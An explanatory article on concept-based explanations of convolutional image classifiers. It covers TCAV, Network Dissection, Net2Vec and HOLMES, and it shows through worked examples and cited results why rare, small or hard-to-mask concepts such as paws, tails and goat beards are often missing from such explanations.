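# Rare and hard-to-mask concepts in concept-based explanations of convolutional networks

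## Concepts, masks and coverage: the terms and the problem

An image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each class it was built to recognise, such as cat, dog or goat. A convolutional neural network, long the standard kind of classifier, computes these scores through millions of multiplications that individually mean nothing to a person. A concept-based explanation is an attempt to describe the outcome in ordinary words, as a list of human-named features, each with a number for how much the classifier relied on it. People explain their own classifications in much the same way. *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a person who justifies the answer "cat" by pointing to the ears, whiskers, paws and tail.

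In this literature, a concept is a feature with a human name that can be present in an image or absent from it. The concepts covered in *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, include whole objects, parts such as a head or a leg, materials, textures and colours. The concept set is all the concepts that a given method can name, so its explanations cannot include any others.

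Concepts can drop out of the set simply because they are small or rare. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested whether networks learn to respond to the parts of objects. They took the parts from PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which annotators had outlined the parts of animals, people and vehicles. Before testing, they removed parts whose width and height averaged 15 pixels or less, such as a person's eyebrow, and parts with ten or fewer examples, such as the bicycle headlight, which had one. That left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Neither cut was careless, since little can be measured from a single example. But the results don't show whether networks respond to eyebrows, and a reader who sees only the table of results can't tell that eyebrows were left out.

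### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network is a stack of layers. Each filter in the first layer is a small grid of learned weights. The network slides this grid across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, sums the products and keeps the sum if it is positive. The resulting grid of values is a feature map. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did most of their work on AlexNet, a 2012 network with 96 filters in its first layer, and so 96 feature maps, and 256 in its fifth and last convolutional layer. Each later layer takes the previous layer's maps as input, which is why early filters respond to edges and colour junctions and later ones to more complicated shapes.

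The maps get smaller toward the end of the network. ResNet-50, a common later network, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 final maps of 7 by 7 values each. To score a class, the network averages each map, multiplies each average by the class's weight for that map, and adds up the products. A last step turns the scores for all the classes into probabilities.

None of the values in this chain is labeled "paw". Someone has to supply the concept from outside the network and link it to either the pixels or the internal values.

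### Two routes to an explanation

In the pixel-based approach, a person or a segmentation program first draws a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the concept in one image. The researcher overwrites those pixels, for instance with grey, runs the network again and measures the drop in the score. This is called ablation, a term that also covers removing a concept from the network's internal values. For example, an invented classifier of cats, dogs and goats might give one photograph a goat probability of 0.92, which falls to 0.55 with the horns greyed out and to 0.90 with the ears greyed out. The drops, 0.37 for the horns and 0.02 for the ears, are the explanation. An advantage of this method is that it measures the effect of an actual change to the image, but a grey patch on a goat is unusual and can itself shift the score. The method also needs a mask for every concept in every image.

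The other route needs example pictures and no masks. Its best-known form is TCAV, testing with concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 and which Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, set out step by step. One collects images that show the concept, say beards, and images that do not, and records the values that each produces at a chosen layer. Every image is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has values. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, and the direction at right angles to it, on the beard side, is the concept vector *c*. To see whether beards matter for the class goat, one takes the training images of goats, *X*, and checks for each image *x* whether a tiny step along *c* would raise the goat score *f*. That is the case when the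 gradient of *f* with respect to the layer's values has a positive product with *c*. The TCAV score is the share of goat images for which it does:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : \nabla f(x)\cdot c > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

The score is evidence only if it differs significantly from the scores of vectors trained on random pictures. It counts the signs of the effects and ignores their sizes, so a concept that would only slightly raise the network's goat output for every goat image gets the full score of 1.

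An experiment that Yeh and colleagues recount explains part of TCAV's appeal. Kim's group trained classifiers on pictures with a caption along the bottom, such as "cab" or "cucumber", so that some models relied on the caption alone and others on the object alone. Fifty people then tried to tell which kind of model they had been given. With heat maps of the important pixels, 52 percent got it right, which is about chance. With TCAV scores, they were almost always right. The comparison favors TCAV somewhat, because the experimenters knew to test for the caption and had put it in the concept set. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) point out in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* that a user of TCAV must know the concepts beforehand. If the set had contained only wheels, windows and yellow paint, TCAV would have scored the caption-reading model on those concepts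 and not on the caption.

In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has a unit for each concept. Each unit learns to signal whether its concept is present, and the network computes the class from these units. The designers therefore have to choose the set of concepts before training starts.

In all these cases the names come from a probe dataset, the labelled images from which a method learns or tests its concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) describes methods that take a trained model and a labelled probe dataset and produce explanations "with the provided concepts". Those concepts can cover some features in much more detail than others. CUB, a dataset of bird photographs often used to test bottleneck models, has 112 concepts. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 14 that describe the tail, 3 the leg and 1 the eye, specifically its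 colour. If a classifier used the shape of the eye, no concept on the list would describe it.

### Why some concepts are hard to include

A rare concept is one that is visible in few of the images used to build or test the explanation. Suppose the probe dataset has 300 photographs, 100 of them of goats, and the goat's beard shows in 20, because the other goats are young, beardless or facing away. A concept vector at the end of ResNet-50 has 2,048 components, and 20 photographs with beards and 20 without are far too few to determine it. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 40 points into two groups of 20, however the labels are assigned, and many different boundaries do so equally well. Which one the linear classifier finds depends on incidental details of those 20 beard photographs, perhaps the grass behind the goats.

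*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) shows how a shortage of examples affects a bottleneck model that detects pain in the faces of sheep. The extended V is clinically the most informative nose shape, but it appears so rarely in the annotated images that the researchers call the weight the model learned for it meaningless. For flipped ears, with 34 examples, the model did better than chance, but on too few cases for a confident estimate. The researchers treat the results as established for only two concepts, which had 80 and 104 examples, and those results were modest. Only 24 images in the collection show severe pain, so the signs a vet would most want explained may well be the ones with the fewest examples.

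Paws are common enough in photographs of animals, but they are hard to mask because they are small. A paw that takes up 1 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image covers about 502 pixels, a patch of roughly 22 by 22. One cell of a 7 by 7 feature map spans 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024, so the paw fills at most half a cell. A 22-pixel square placed at random on the grid lies wholly inside one cell only about 12 percent of the time, and otherwise spans two or four cells. Even when the paw lies inside one cell, a method that marks concepts by selecting whole cells will produce a mask that is about half paw and half other content.

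The cells are also blurrier than their size suggests, because each value depends on a much wider stretch of the image than its own square. In AlexNet's fifth layer this stretch covers most of the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured what that costs. They treated each filter as a detector of parts and graded it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds many instances with few false alarms. Using the raw stretch of image as the detection, the best single filter for each part averaged 6.1. With a correction, trained separately for each filter and part, that shifted and resized the region to fit, the average was 19.0. Even then, and with the best combination of filters that a search could find, the figures for the cat came out very unequal:

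| Part of the cat | Average precision, best combination of fifth-layer filters |
|---|---|
| Head | 59.1 |
| Ear | 20.3 |
| Tail | 6.1 |
| Paw | 3.4 |

Across all the parts, size and precision had a correlation of 0.7. Exceptions included bicycle wheels and people's heads, which take up only about a fifth of the object but still scored around 60. Both are very useful for identifying the object they belong to.

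AlexNet is an old network, and later work offers more evidence that networks represent small parts. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) connected ResNet-50 to an image generator, changed one internal unit at a time and observed how the generated dog changed. A few units altered little besides the length of the legs or the size of the ears or eyes. The images were all synthetic, so the result may not hold for photographs. But it suggests that a network can hold fairly specific information about a small part even when a 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to locate it.

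The base of a tail poses a different problem, because no clear line separates it from the body. Two careful annotators may place the boundary several pixels apart. On a tail 12 pixels wide and 42 long, again about 1 percent of the image, moving the base by 6 pixels adds or removes 72 pixels, a seventh of the mask. The same 72 pixels are less than 1 percent of a 10,000-pixel body. Ablating the tail with the looser mask also removes part of the rump, so it is unclear which of them lowered the score. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar case, a face with sunglasses, where the mask for the glasses may have to exclude the nose and ears.

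Masks this detailed are hard to find. Wehrheim and colleagues knew of no large segmentation dataset that was detailed enough, so they labelled five images per class themselves, using nine kinds of part, and trained a small segmentation model on them. Programs that draw masks on request have greatly reduced this work, but vague borders are still a problem. SAM 3, a recent example, takes a short noun phrase and outlines whatever fits it. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) shows a room in which SAM 3's mask for "shadow" also covers a dark sofa.

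Concept vectors learned without masks can still respond to a neighbouring concept. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (2020) describes concept vectors for a network that sorts photographs of celebrities by gender, along with maps of where in the picture each vector responds. The vectors for facial hair all detected their concepts with more than 80 percent accuracy, but the maps for sideburns never picked out sideburns, only beards in general. Many men with sideburns presumably also have beards, so a vector that responds to beards would still predict sideburns with good accuracy.

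A single concept can have all of these problems. The goat's beard, for example, is rare and small, and it merges into the throat. More photographs of goats would help with the rarity but would not make the 7 by 7 grid any finer.

### Unused, or impossible to name

A concept may be absent from an explanation because the classifier does not use it, or because the concept could not have appeared there. These two cases are easy to confuse, and they call for opposite conclusions.

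Sometimes a part really does matter less to the classifier. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) reports a test on 3,558 images from 76 animal classes, with the positions of eyes and feet marked. The test used a method that learns which regions of each image to delete to lower the class score, and compared the method's output around the eyes with its output around the feet. The eyes mattered more in all 76 classes, by a wide margin for tigers and a very small one for bison. Because the test included feet as well as eyes, the result is evidence about the classifier.

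*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) includes white fur on the paws and large paws in its concept list for telling huskies from wolves. Its list for telling cats from dogs has whiskers, pointed ears, snouts and wagging tails, but no paws. A cat-and-dog classifier might rely heavily on paws, and an explanation drawn from that list would omit them without any sign of a gap. It would probably credit a concept that tends to appear alongside paws, such as "four-legged".

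The same is true of the goat photograph, whose explanation listed horns at 0.37 and ears at 0.02. Suppose that greying out the beard would have lowered the probability by 0.30. If nobody drew a mask for the beard, the explanation has no row for it, and the horns appear to be almost the only concept that matters. The missing row shows only that nobody outlined the beard, whereas a beard row of 0.00 would have been a finding about the classifier.

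Low scores for concepts that did get into the set are harder to interpret. The cat paw's 3.4 could mean that AlexNet makes little use of paws, or that the test was not sensitive enough to detect them. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that parts that help recognition emerge more strongly in the network, as do larger parts, and the paw's low score fits either pattern. They also showed people the images on which each filter responded most and asked whether the highlighted regions had something in common. From the answers, they found that the network responded to several parts that PASCAL-Part had never labelled.

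Coverage is how much of what the classifier relies on appears in the concept set. It differs from faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier computes, though poor coverage usually reduces faithfulness too. The goat explanation left out the second most important feature, the beard, even though every figure in it was correct. Yeh and colleagues warn that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the critical one remains undiscovered. They propose measuring completeness, a score for how well the classifier's predictions can be recovered from the concepts alone. A low score would suggest that something is missing, but a person would still have to work out what it was.

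## Labelled concept datasets: Network Dissection and the choice of probe images

One way to leave fewer gaps in a concept set is to make it very large, label it once and use it on every network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five existing image collections into Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), a probe dataset with 1,197 concepts. They checked the units of several networks against every concept. A unit computes one feature map; other papers call it a filter or a neuron. Six years later, *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* still described Broden as the most commonly used probe dataset.

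| Category | Labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The labels add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Parts have more images per label than objects on average, but a few very common parts can raise that average considerably. Bau and colleagues give no figures for individual parts, so their paper does not show how many images have a labelled paw or tail. They left out every label with fewer than ten images and do not list the labels they removed.

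The dataset does include paws and tails. In *Net2Vec*, a follow-up that used the same data, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found both among the concepts closest to "dog". The dataset also includes the eyebrow, which Gonzalez-Garcia's group had removed because of its size. Fong and Vedaldi list it in a group of human parts in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*.

Merging the collections into Broden lost some detail. PASCAL-Part, one of the five collections, has a label for the left front leg of a cat. Broden replaces this with "cat", "leg" and the colour of the pixels. Because Broden has no label for a cat's leg, if a unit responded only to cats' legs, the method would compare it with every labelled leg and count all the non-cat legs as misses.

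### How a unit gets a name

Network Dissection treats each unit's feature map as a crude mask and looks for the concept that the mask fits best. Bau and colleagues ran every Broden image through the network, recorded each unit's values at every position, and set a threshold for the unit that only 0.5 percent of those values exceeded. They then enlarged each map to the image's size by bilinear interpolation, which fills in intermediate values between grid points, and marked every pixel that reached the threshold.

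The marked area $M_k(x)$ is unit *k*'s mask for image *x*. The last step compares it with $L_c(x)$, the annotators' mask for concept *c*, by intersection over union, or IoU. This is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the images before the division:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

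The sums cover all images with at least one label from the concept's category, so the score for "tail" is computed over every image with any labelled part. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its IoU for that concept exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, Network Dissection labels it with only the highest-scoring one.

That is a low threshold, since two masks of equal size pass it if they share about 8 percent of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This was enough to compare networks, which was their purpose, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a particular network has a detector for tails.

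Bau and colleagues also tested the names on people, using units that people had already managed to describe. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's strongest regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71 percent of the names from Network Dissection and 91 percent of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden, whose colours and textures matched only a minority of the good descriptions, and write that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set".

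### What the score does to small and rare parts

IoU penalises small parts because the feature map is coarse. Take the 7 by 7 map from the previous section, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and ignore interpolation, so that a unit can mark only whole cells. Even if the unit always marks the best cells available, its score depends heavily on the size of the part and on where it falls:

| Part, in pixels | Position | Cells marked | Highest possible IoU |
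|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | Inside one cell | 1 | 400 / 1,024 = 0.39 |
| 20 by 20 | Centred where four cells meet | 4 | 400 / 4,096 = 0.10 |
| 120 by 120 | Inside a block of 4 by 4 cells | 16 | 14,400 / 16,384 = 0.88 |
| 120 by 120 | Centred on one cell | 9 | 9,216 / 14,400 = 0.64 |

These figures are approximate, because interpolation can shrink the marked area around a single high value to less than a cell. All four scores exceed 0.04, so small size alone would not exclude a paw.

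Summing over images before dividing does more harm. Suppose ten photographs show a paw, nine as a 20 by 20 pixel patch where four cells meet and one as a 120 by 120 close-up. A unit that finds the paw in all ten gets 18,000 shared pixels out of a union of 53,248, an IoU of 0.34. A unit that finds only the close-up gets 14,400 out of 19,984, an IoU of 0.72, so it scores about twice as high despite missing nine of the ten paws.

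The threshold creates a separate problem for rare concepts, which can have enough images to enter Broden and still have almost no chance of becoming the name of a unit. Every unit marks about 0.5 percent of the dataset, whatever it detects, which is the area of 50 whole images in a set of 10,000. To reach an IoU of 0.04 with such a unit, a concept's masks must cover at least the area of 2 whole images, even if the unit marks every pixel of the concept. A paw that fills 1 percent of an image would have to appear in about 200 of the 10,000, and a concept with the minimum of ten images would have to fill a fifth of each one. The exact limits shift if the unit is more or less active on the images that count toward the score. But a unit that responded strongly only to beards would still have to mark 50 images' worth of pixels, most of them where it responded weakly to other things.

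### Combining units: Net2Vec

Scoring one unit at a time also misses any concept that a network spreads over several units. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. With a matching change to the next layer, the network would have classified every image exactly as before, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. They reasonably took this as evidence that training tends to line up single units with concepts. The result also means that a concept can lose its detector without the layer losing any information about it.

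Net2Vec looks for combinations. Fong and Vedaldi kept the 0.5 percent threshold $T_k$ but learned a weight $w_k$ for each unit, separately for each concept. At each position, the sum of the weights of all the units above their thresholds decides whether the concept is there:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is unit *k*'s feature map, the bracket equals 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if this value is above one half. The weights form a concept vector. Fong and Vedaldi dropped eight scene concepts because they had no images left for testing, and only 682 of the remaining 1,189 concepts had masks to learn from.

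On average the combinations did much better than the best single units, for some colours by a factor of four. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7 percent of the concepts and did worse for the other 166 or so. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of these 166 were either rare or small. The rare ones had between 10 and 100 training images, and the weights overfitted to them. The small ones filled less than 1 percent of the image on average, and training was unstable for them.

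The instability is related to how the method weighted errors. To keep large backgrounds from swamping small objects, it weighted errors on concept pixels more heavily the smaller the concept was. If a concept fills 1 percent of its images, a missed concept pixel counts 99 times as much as a false alarm elsewhere. On a coarse map, those few heavily weighted pixels share cells with lightly weighted ones, and no weighting of the units can get both right. Adding units made this worse for parts, whose masks were best with 8 units and deteriorated with more, whereas masks for objects were best with 16.

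A separate experiment tested only for a concept's presence anywhere in the image, so size mattered less. The combination did worse than the best single unit for 133 concepts in the same layer. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. This is fairly direct evidence that rarity hurts a concept vector even when the task doesn't require drawing or matching an outline.

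The comparison of networks suggests that some of the trouble with masks comes from the low resolution of the feature maps. GoogLeNet's last layer, with 7 by 7 maps, did worse than VGG16, whose maps measure 14 by 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 by 14 maps did better than both. The two GoogLeNet layers also differ in what they represent, so resolution may not be the whole reason. Even so, testing only the last layer would have underestimated what GoogLeNet represents.

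Net2Vec also removed the limit on rare concepts that comes from counting a unit's activity across all images. It computes the IoU only over images that contain the concept, and for masks it trains only on those images too. The IoU therefore misses false positives in images without the concept. For example, a vector for beards that also marked the bare throats of beardless goats would be penalized only where a beardless goat shared an image with a bearded one.

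Vectors for small animal parts may also encode much about the whole animal. Fong and Vedaldi compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Among the vectors they learned from whole-image labels, the nearest to "dog" were "muzzle" at 0.73 and "paw" at 0.65. Pictures that show a paw usually also show a dog or a cat, so the paw vector may have the same fault as the sideburns vector in the previous section, which responded to beards.

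Network Dissection can also give a unit too narrow a label. One AlexNet unit responded to the torsos of grazing animals. In the supplement, its IoU is 0.213 for sheep, 0.209 for horses and 0.197 for cows, so choosing the concept with the highest score would label it "sheep" by a margin of 0.004.

### Does the background get into the concept?

Researchers still use Net2Vec's basic recipe. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much its vectors depend on an object's surroundings. The study covered seven networks, including convolutional classifiers, transformers and object detectors, and more than 50 concepts from Pascal VOC and ImageNetS50. It left out the 0.5 percent threshold and learned the weights from the raw feature maps.

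They trained the concept vectors on ordinary photographs. For the test they cut each object out of its photograph and pasted it onto scenes of ten kinds, such as fields, roads, living rooms and engine rooms. They compared the IoU on each kind of scene with the IoU on scenes drawn at random. These are some of the relative changes, in percent, averaged over the seven networks:

| Concept | Field | Indoors | Machinery | Road | Original photograph |
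|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | +7.1 | −9.0 | −18.7 | −2.0 | +21.2 |
| Cow | +8.8 | −19.1 | −17.9 | +0.2 | +14.7 |
| Cat | −1.9 | +8.4 | −0.3 | +2.1 | +10.6 |
| Train | +14.8 | −22.8 | −32.5 | −4.9 | +12.2 |

Cats did better indoors and cows did worse, as one would expect if the vectors had picked up some of the usual surroundings. Nearly every concept did poorly against machinery, perhaps because of its busy texture. This reflects a difficult background rather than a learned association. The same is probably true of the potted plant's 16.5 percent drop in gardens, since green leaves are hard to tell from other green leaves.

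Schwalbe and colleagues single out roads as alarming, because a driving system must recognise an animal that has wandered onto one. Their figures only weakly support this particular concern, and the evidence for background bias in general is much stronger. On roads, the IoU fell by 0.9 percent for the red fox and rose by 0.7 percent for the wild boar. The larger drops were for boats (10.9 percent) and street signs (9.7 percent).

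Vectors trained on objects with swapped backgrounds did better on unfamiliar scenes and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. One new background per training image was enough. So at least part of the bias had come from the example images and not from the network. This is encouraging for rare concepts, where twenty example photographs may easily have the same background, such as grass.

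But the study tested whole objects. A goat's beard is surrounded mostly by the rest of the goat, so pasting the animal onto a road would leave the throat next to the beard. Testing whether a beard vector relies on the throat would require altering the goat itself in the image.

### The same network with different probe images

If a few backgrounds can change a concept vector, a different collection of images ought to change it more. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* tests this on a single ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers applied three explanation methods to it, once with the 19,733 images that Broden takes from ADE20k, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, and once with the 10,103 that it takes from Pascal.

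The simplest method was a regression that predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image. For an ice hockey arena, the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. For a cornfield, they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

With Network Dissection, the second method, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off with both datasets. About half of them received quite different names from the two datasets (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (IoU 0.171). Only 7 of the 69 units passed the cut-off for both of their names, so most of the differences don't seem to come from units that respond to two things.

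For the third method, TCAV, the researchers learned one vector from each dataset for each of 32 concepts. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, which means they were almost at right angles. Both sets of vectors still separated images with the concept from images without it, with mean scores of 92.0 on ADE20k and 88.1 on Pascal, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A concept vector can therefore separate images well even when its direction depends mostly on the dataset it was learned from.

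The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different things in different proportions. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images, so whether "dog" is a rare concept depends on the probe dataset. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a bed with a person or an animal asleep on it, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. The comparison of TCAV vectors probably understates the problem for rare concepts, because it included only concepts found in more than 1 percent of the combined images.

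The probe images also limit how much of a network's behaviour an explanation can recover, whichever concepts it uses. The researchers kept the network's internal features and retrained only its last layer on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions for 63.7 percent of the Pascal images and 75.7 percent of the ADE20k images. Concept labels alone provide less information than the full features, so the researchers treat these figures as upper bounds on what an explanation using only those labels could recover. For a bird classifier tested on CUB, where the probe images resemble the training images, the figure was 89.3 percent. They recommend choosing probe images that resemble the training data, which is sound advice but hard to follow because few datasets have concept labels.

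### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the class "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" assumes that the network can recognise toilets. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* tested how well a simple linear model could recognise each concept from a ResNet18's features, and compared this with how well the scene classifier recognised its classes.

A fair comparison must account for base rates, the shares of images that contain each concept or class. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of the images with dogs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In Pascal, where 12 percent of images contain dogs, about 92 percent of its detections are correct. In ADE20k, where 0.5 percent do, only about 29 percent of the same detector's detections are correct. The researchers therefore used a normalised average precision, which recalculates every score as if all concepts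 and classes were equally common. They set the shared base rate to that of a single class, 1 in 365 for the scenes and 1 in 200 for CUB.

Even so, the concepts scored much lower than the classes. The median score was 7.6 percent for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5 percent for the scene classes, and 2.3 percent for the bird concepts, compared with 65.9 percent for the bird species.

The researchers then examined the five most important concepts for each of ten randomly chosen scene classes, as ranked by a method that breaks a class down into a weighted sum of concept vectors. Of those 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the class they explained, with at least two in every class. For the bathroom class, at 43.3 percent, all five concepts were harder to learn: toilet (39.9 percent), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

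These results cast doubt on explanations in which the network first detects a screen door and then uses that to identify a bathroom, but they do not show that the network cannot detect screen doors. Normalising corrects for a concept's rarity in the test but not in training. The scene classifier was trained on 1.6 million images, several thousand per class, while the average object in Broden has 491 and some have barely more than ten. The linear model might have done far better with as many labelled screen doors as bathrooms. The researchers advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Until more images are available, following that advice would remove many rare concepts whether or not the network uses them.

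### Short lists and rare concepts

Large concept sets also require a lot of effort from the reader. In the same study, 125 people recruited online looked at photographs, ticked which concepts on a list were present, and guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per image |
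|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With longer concept lists, people took more time and overlooked more of what was in the picture. Their guesses hardly changed, and were barely better than with plain examples.

The participants then saw how many of the network's predictions an explanation could reproduce with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose the length they preferred. Of these, 33 percent chose 16 concepts, 28 percent chose 8, 21 percent chose 32 and only 6 percent chose 64. Some said that fewer was better, and others that the extra concepts added too little accuracy to be worth reading. The researchers recommend staying under 32. They based this limit on preference and on how well people spotted the concepts, since accuracy was no basis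 for choosing one length over another. The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list.

The trouble is how the list gets shorter. The regression in this study is a common type that adds a penalty for every unit of weight it gives to a concept. A larger penalty λ leaves fewer concepts in the explanation. Concept *j* gets a weight other than zero only if

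$$p_j\,|\bar r_j| > \lambda$$

where $p_j$ is the share of images that show the concept and $\bar r_j$ is the average error that the explanation makes on those images without it. Return to the 300 photographs of the previous section, 20 of which show a goat's beard, and suppose that 80 show horns. Suppose also that leaving out the horns causes an average error of 0.10 where horns are visible, and leaving out the beard causes an error of 0.30 where a beard is visible. The horns reach 80/300 × 0.10 = 0.027 and the beard 20/300 × 0.30 = 0.020. With λ at 0.025, the horns stay and the beard goes, although it matters three times as much in the photographs that show it.

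Designers of bottleneck models often shorten the list of concepts before training. They keep only the CUB concepts that are typical of at least 10 of the 200 bird species. This rule keeps the list manageable and gives each concept plenty of examples, but it also removes markings that only a few species share, which birdwatchers often use to tell species apart.

The limit on how many concepts a reader can handle applies only to the concepts shown, though. A method could keep hundreds of concepts and show only the few that matter most for each photograph, so that a beard would be listed only when explaining an image such as a bearded goat. The study's participants used one fixed list for all the images they saw, so it did not test this approach.

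## HOLMES: explaining an animal by its head, legs, fur and tail

A method can also keep its explanations short by giving each class its own list of concepts. *HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues, 2023) lists the parts of the object. When a network classifies a photograph as a horse, the method looks up the parts of a horse, locates each one in the photograph, covers it with grey and measures how far the horse score falls. The name is short for "holonym-meronym", linguists' terms for a whole and its part.

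HOLMES makes masks from the network's feature maps, so it doesn't need hand-drawn outlines. This should help with concepts that are hard to mask. But every mask has the same area, which makes the results for small parts hard to interpret. The lists of parts also leave out some of the animals' most distinctive features, such as the horns of an ibex.

### From a class name to a score drop

HOLMES starts from a knowledge base, a database of facts such as "a horse has a tail". If the database has no entry for a class, HOLMES uses the parts of a broader class, such as bird for seagull. It then discards every part that lies wholly inside another. For a cat, this keeps the head, legs, feet and tail and removes the mouth and whiskers.

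Dibitonto and colleagues next collected pictures of each part in two ways. For 13 classes, they cut the parts out of photographs in PASCAL-Part, using the boxes around them. For another 81 classes, taken from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they searched the web for phrases such as "sorrel head" (a sorrel is a chestnut horse). They took up to 40 images per part from Google and 60 from Bing, and added visually similar ones. Programs then removed duplicates and images that looked unlike the rest, leaving about 320 of the original 450 images per part. Broden accepted labels with as few as ten images, so a web search can supply plenty of images of a part that is rare in labelled datasets.

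All the experiments used VGG16 trained on ImageNet. HOLMES keeps VGG16's convolutional layers unchanged and trains new final layers for each class to tell that class's parts apart. If the new layers can learn to recognise a tail, the features VGG16 uses for its own classifications must contain some information about tails.

To find the tail in a photograph, HOLMES uses Grad-CAM, a common way of making heatmaps. Grad-CAM weights each feature map $A_k$ by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the part's score with respect to the values in that map, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

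$$H_p=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

In VGG16's last convolutional layer, this gives a grid of 14 by 14 values, which HOLMES enlarges to the size of the image. Pixels at or above the 83rd percentile of the heatmap become the mask. HOLMES fills them with grey, although Dibitonto and colleagues note that a uniform patch has a shape of its own and can slightly bias the prediction. It then runs the original classifier again. If *f(x)* is the class score for the photograph and $f(x_{-p})$ the score with part *p* covered, the score drop is

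$$s_p=100\times\frac{f(x)-f(x_{-p})}{f(x)}$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is thus a 25 percent drop. The explanation includes the part only if its drop exceeds 10 percent and its detector has a calibrated F1 score, a measure of reliability, of at least 0.7.

### Where the lists come from

General knowledge bases list few parts per object. In *Do Dogs have Whiskers?*, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues (2020) counted 9,098 "has part" relations in WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and 12,988 in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Among words that a ten-year-old would know, WordNet has 1,399 relations for 787 objects, or fewer than two parts per object. They built a larger resource from general statements such as "Dogs have tails", with 15,200 relations for 3,294 common objects, or nearly five parts per object.

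The parts were deliberately collected as ones a person might mention, and they may not be the ones a classifier relies on. Adding more parts by inference is not an easy solution either. One database got most of its 6.5 million part relations by assigning the parts of general categories to more specific ones, and a random sample of ten relations included the liver as a part of a chiropodist.

For the ImageNet classes, HOLMES took its parts from VISA, a dataset of visual attributes, and Dibitonto and colleagues sorted out by hand which parts lay inside others. These are some of the lists that resulted, along with the two PASCAL-Part lists for farm animals that lack a tail:

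| Class | Parts that HOLMES can name | Some features it cannot name |
|---|---|---|
| Cow (PASCAL-Part) | head, torso, leg, horn | tail |
| Sheep (PASCAL-Part) | head, torso, leg | tail |
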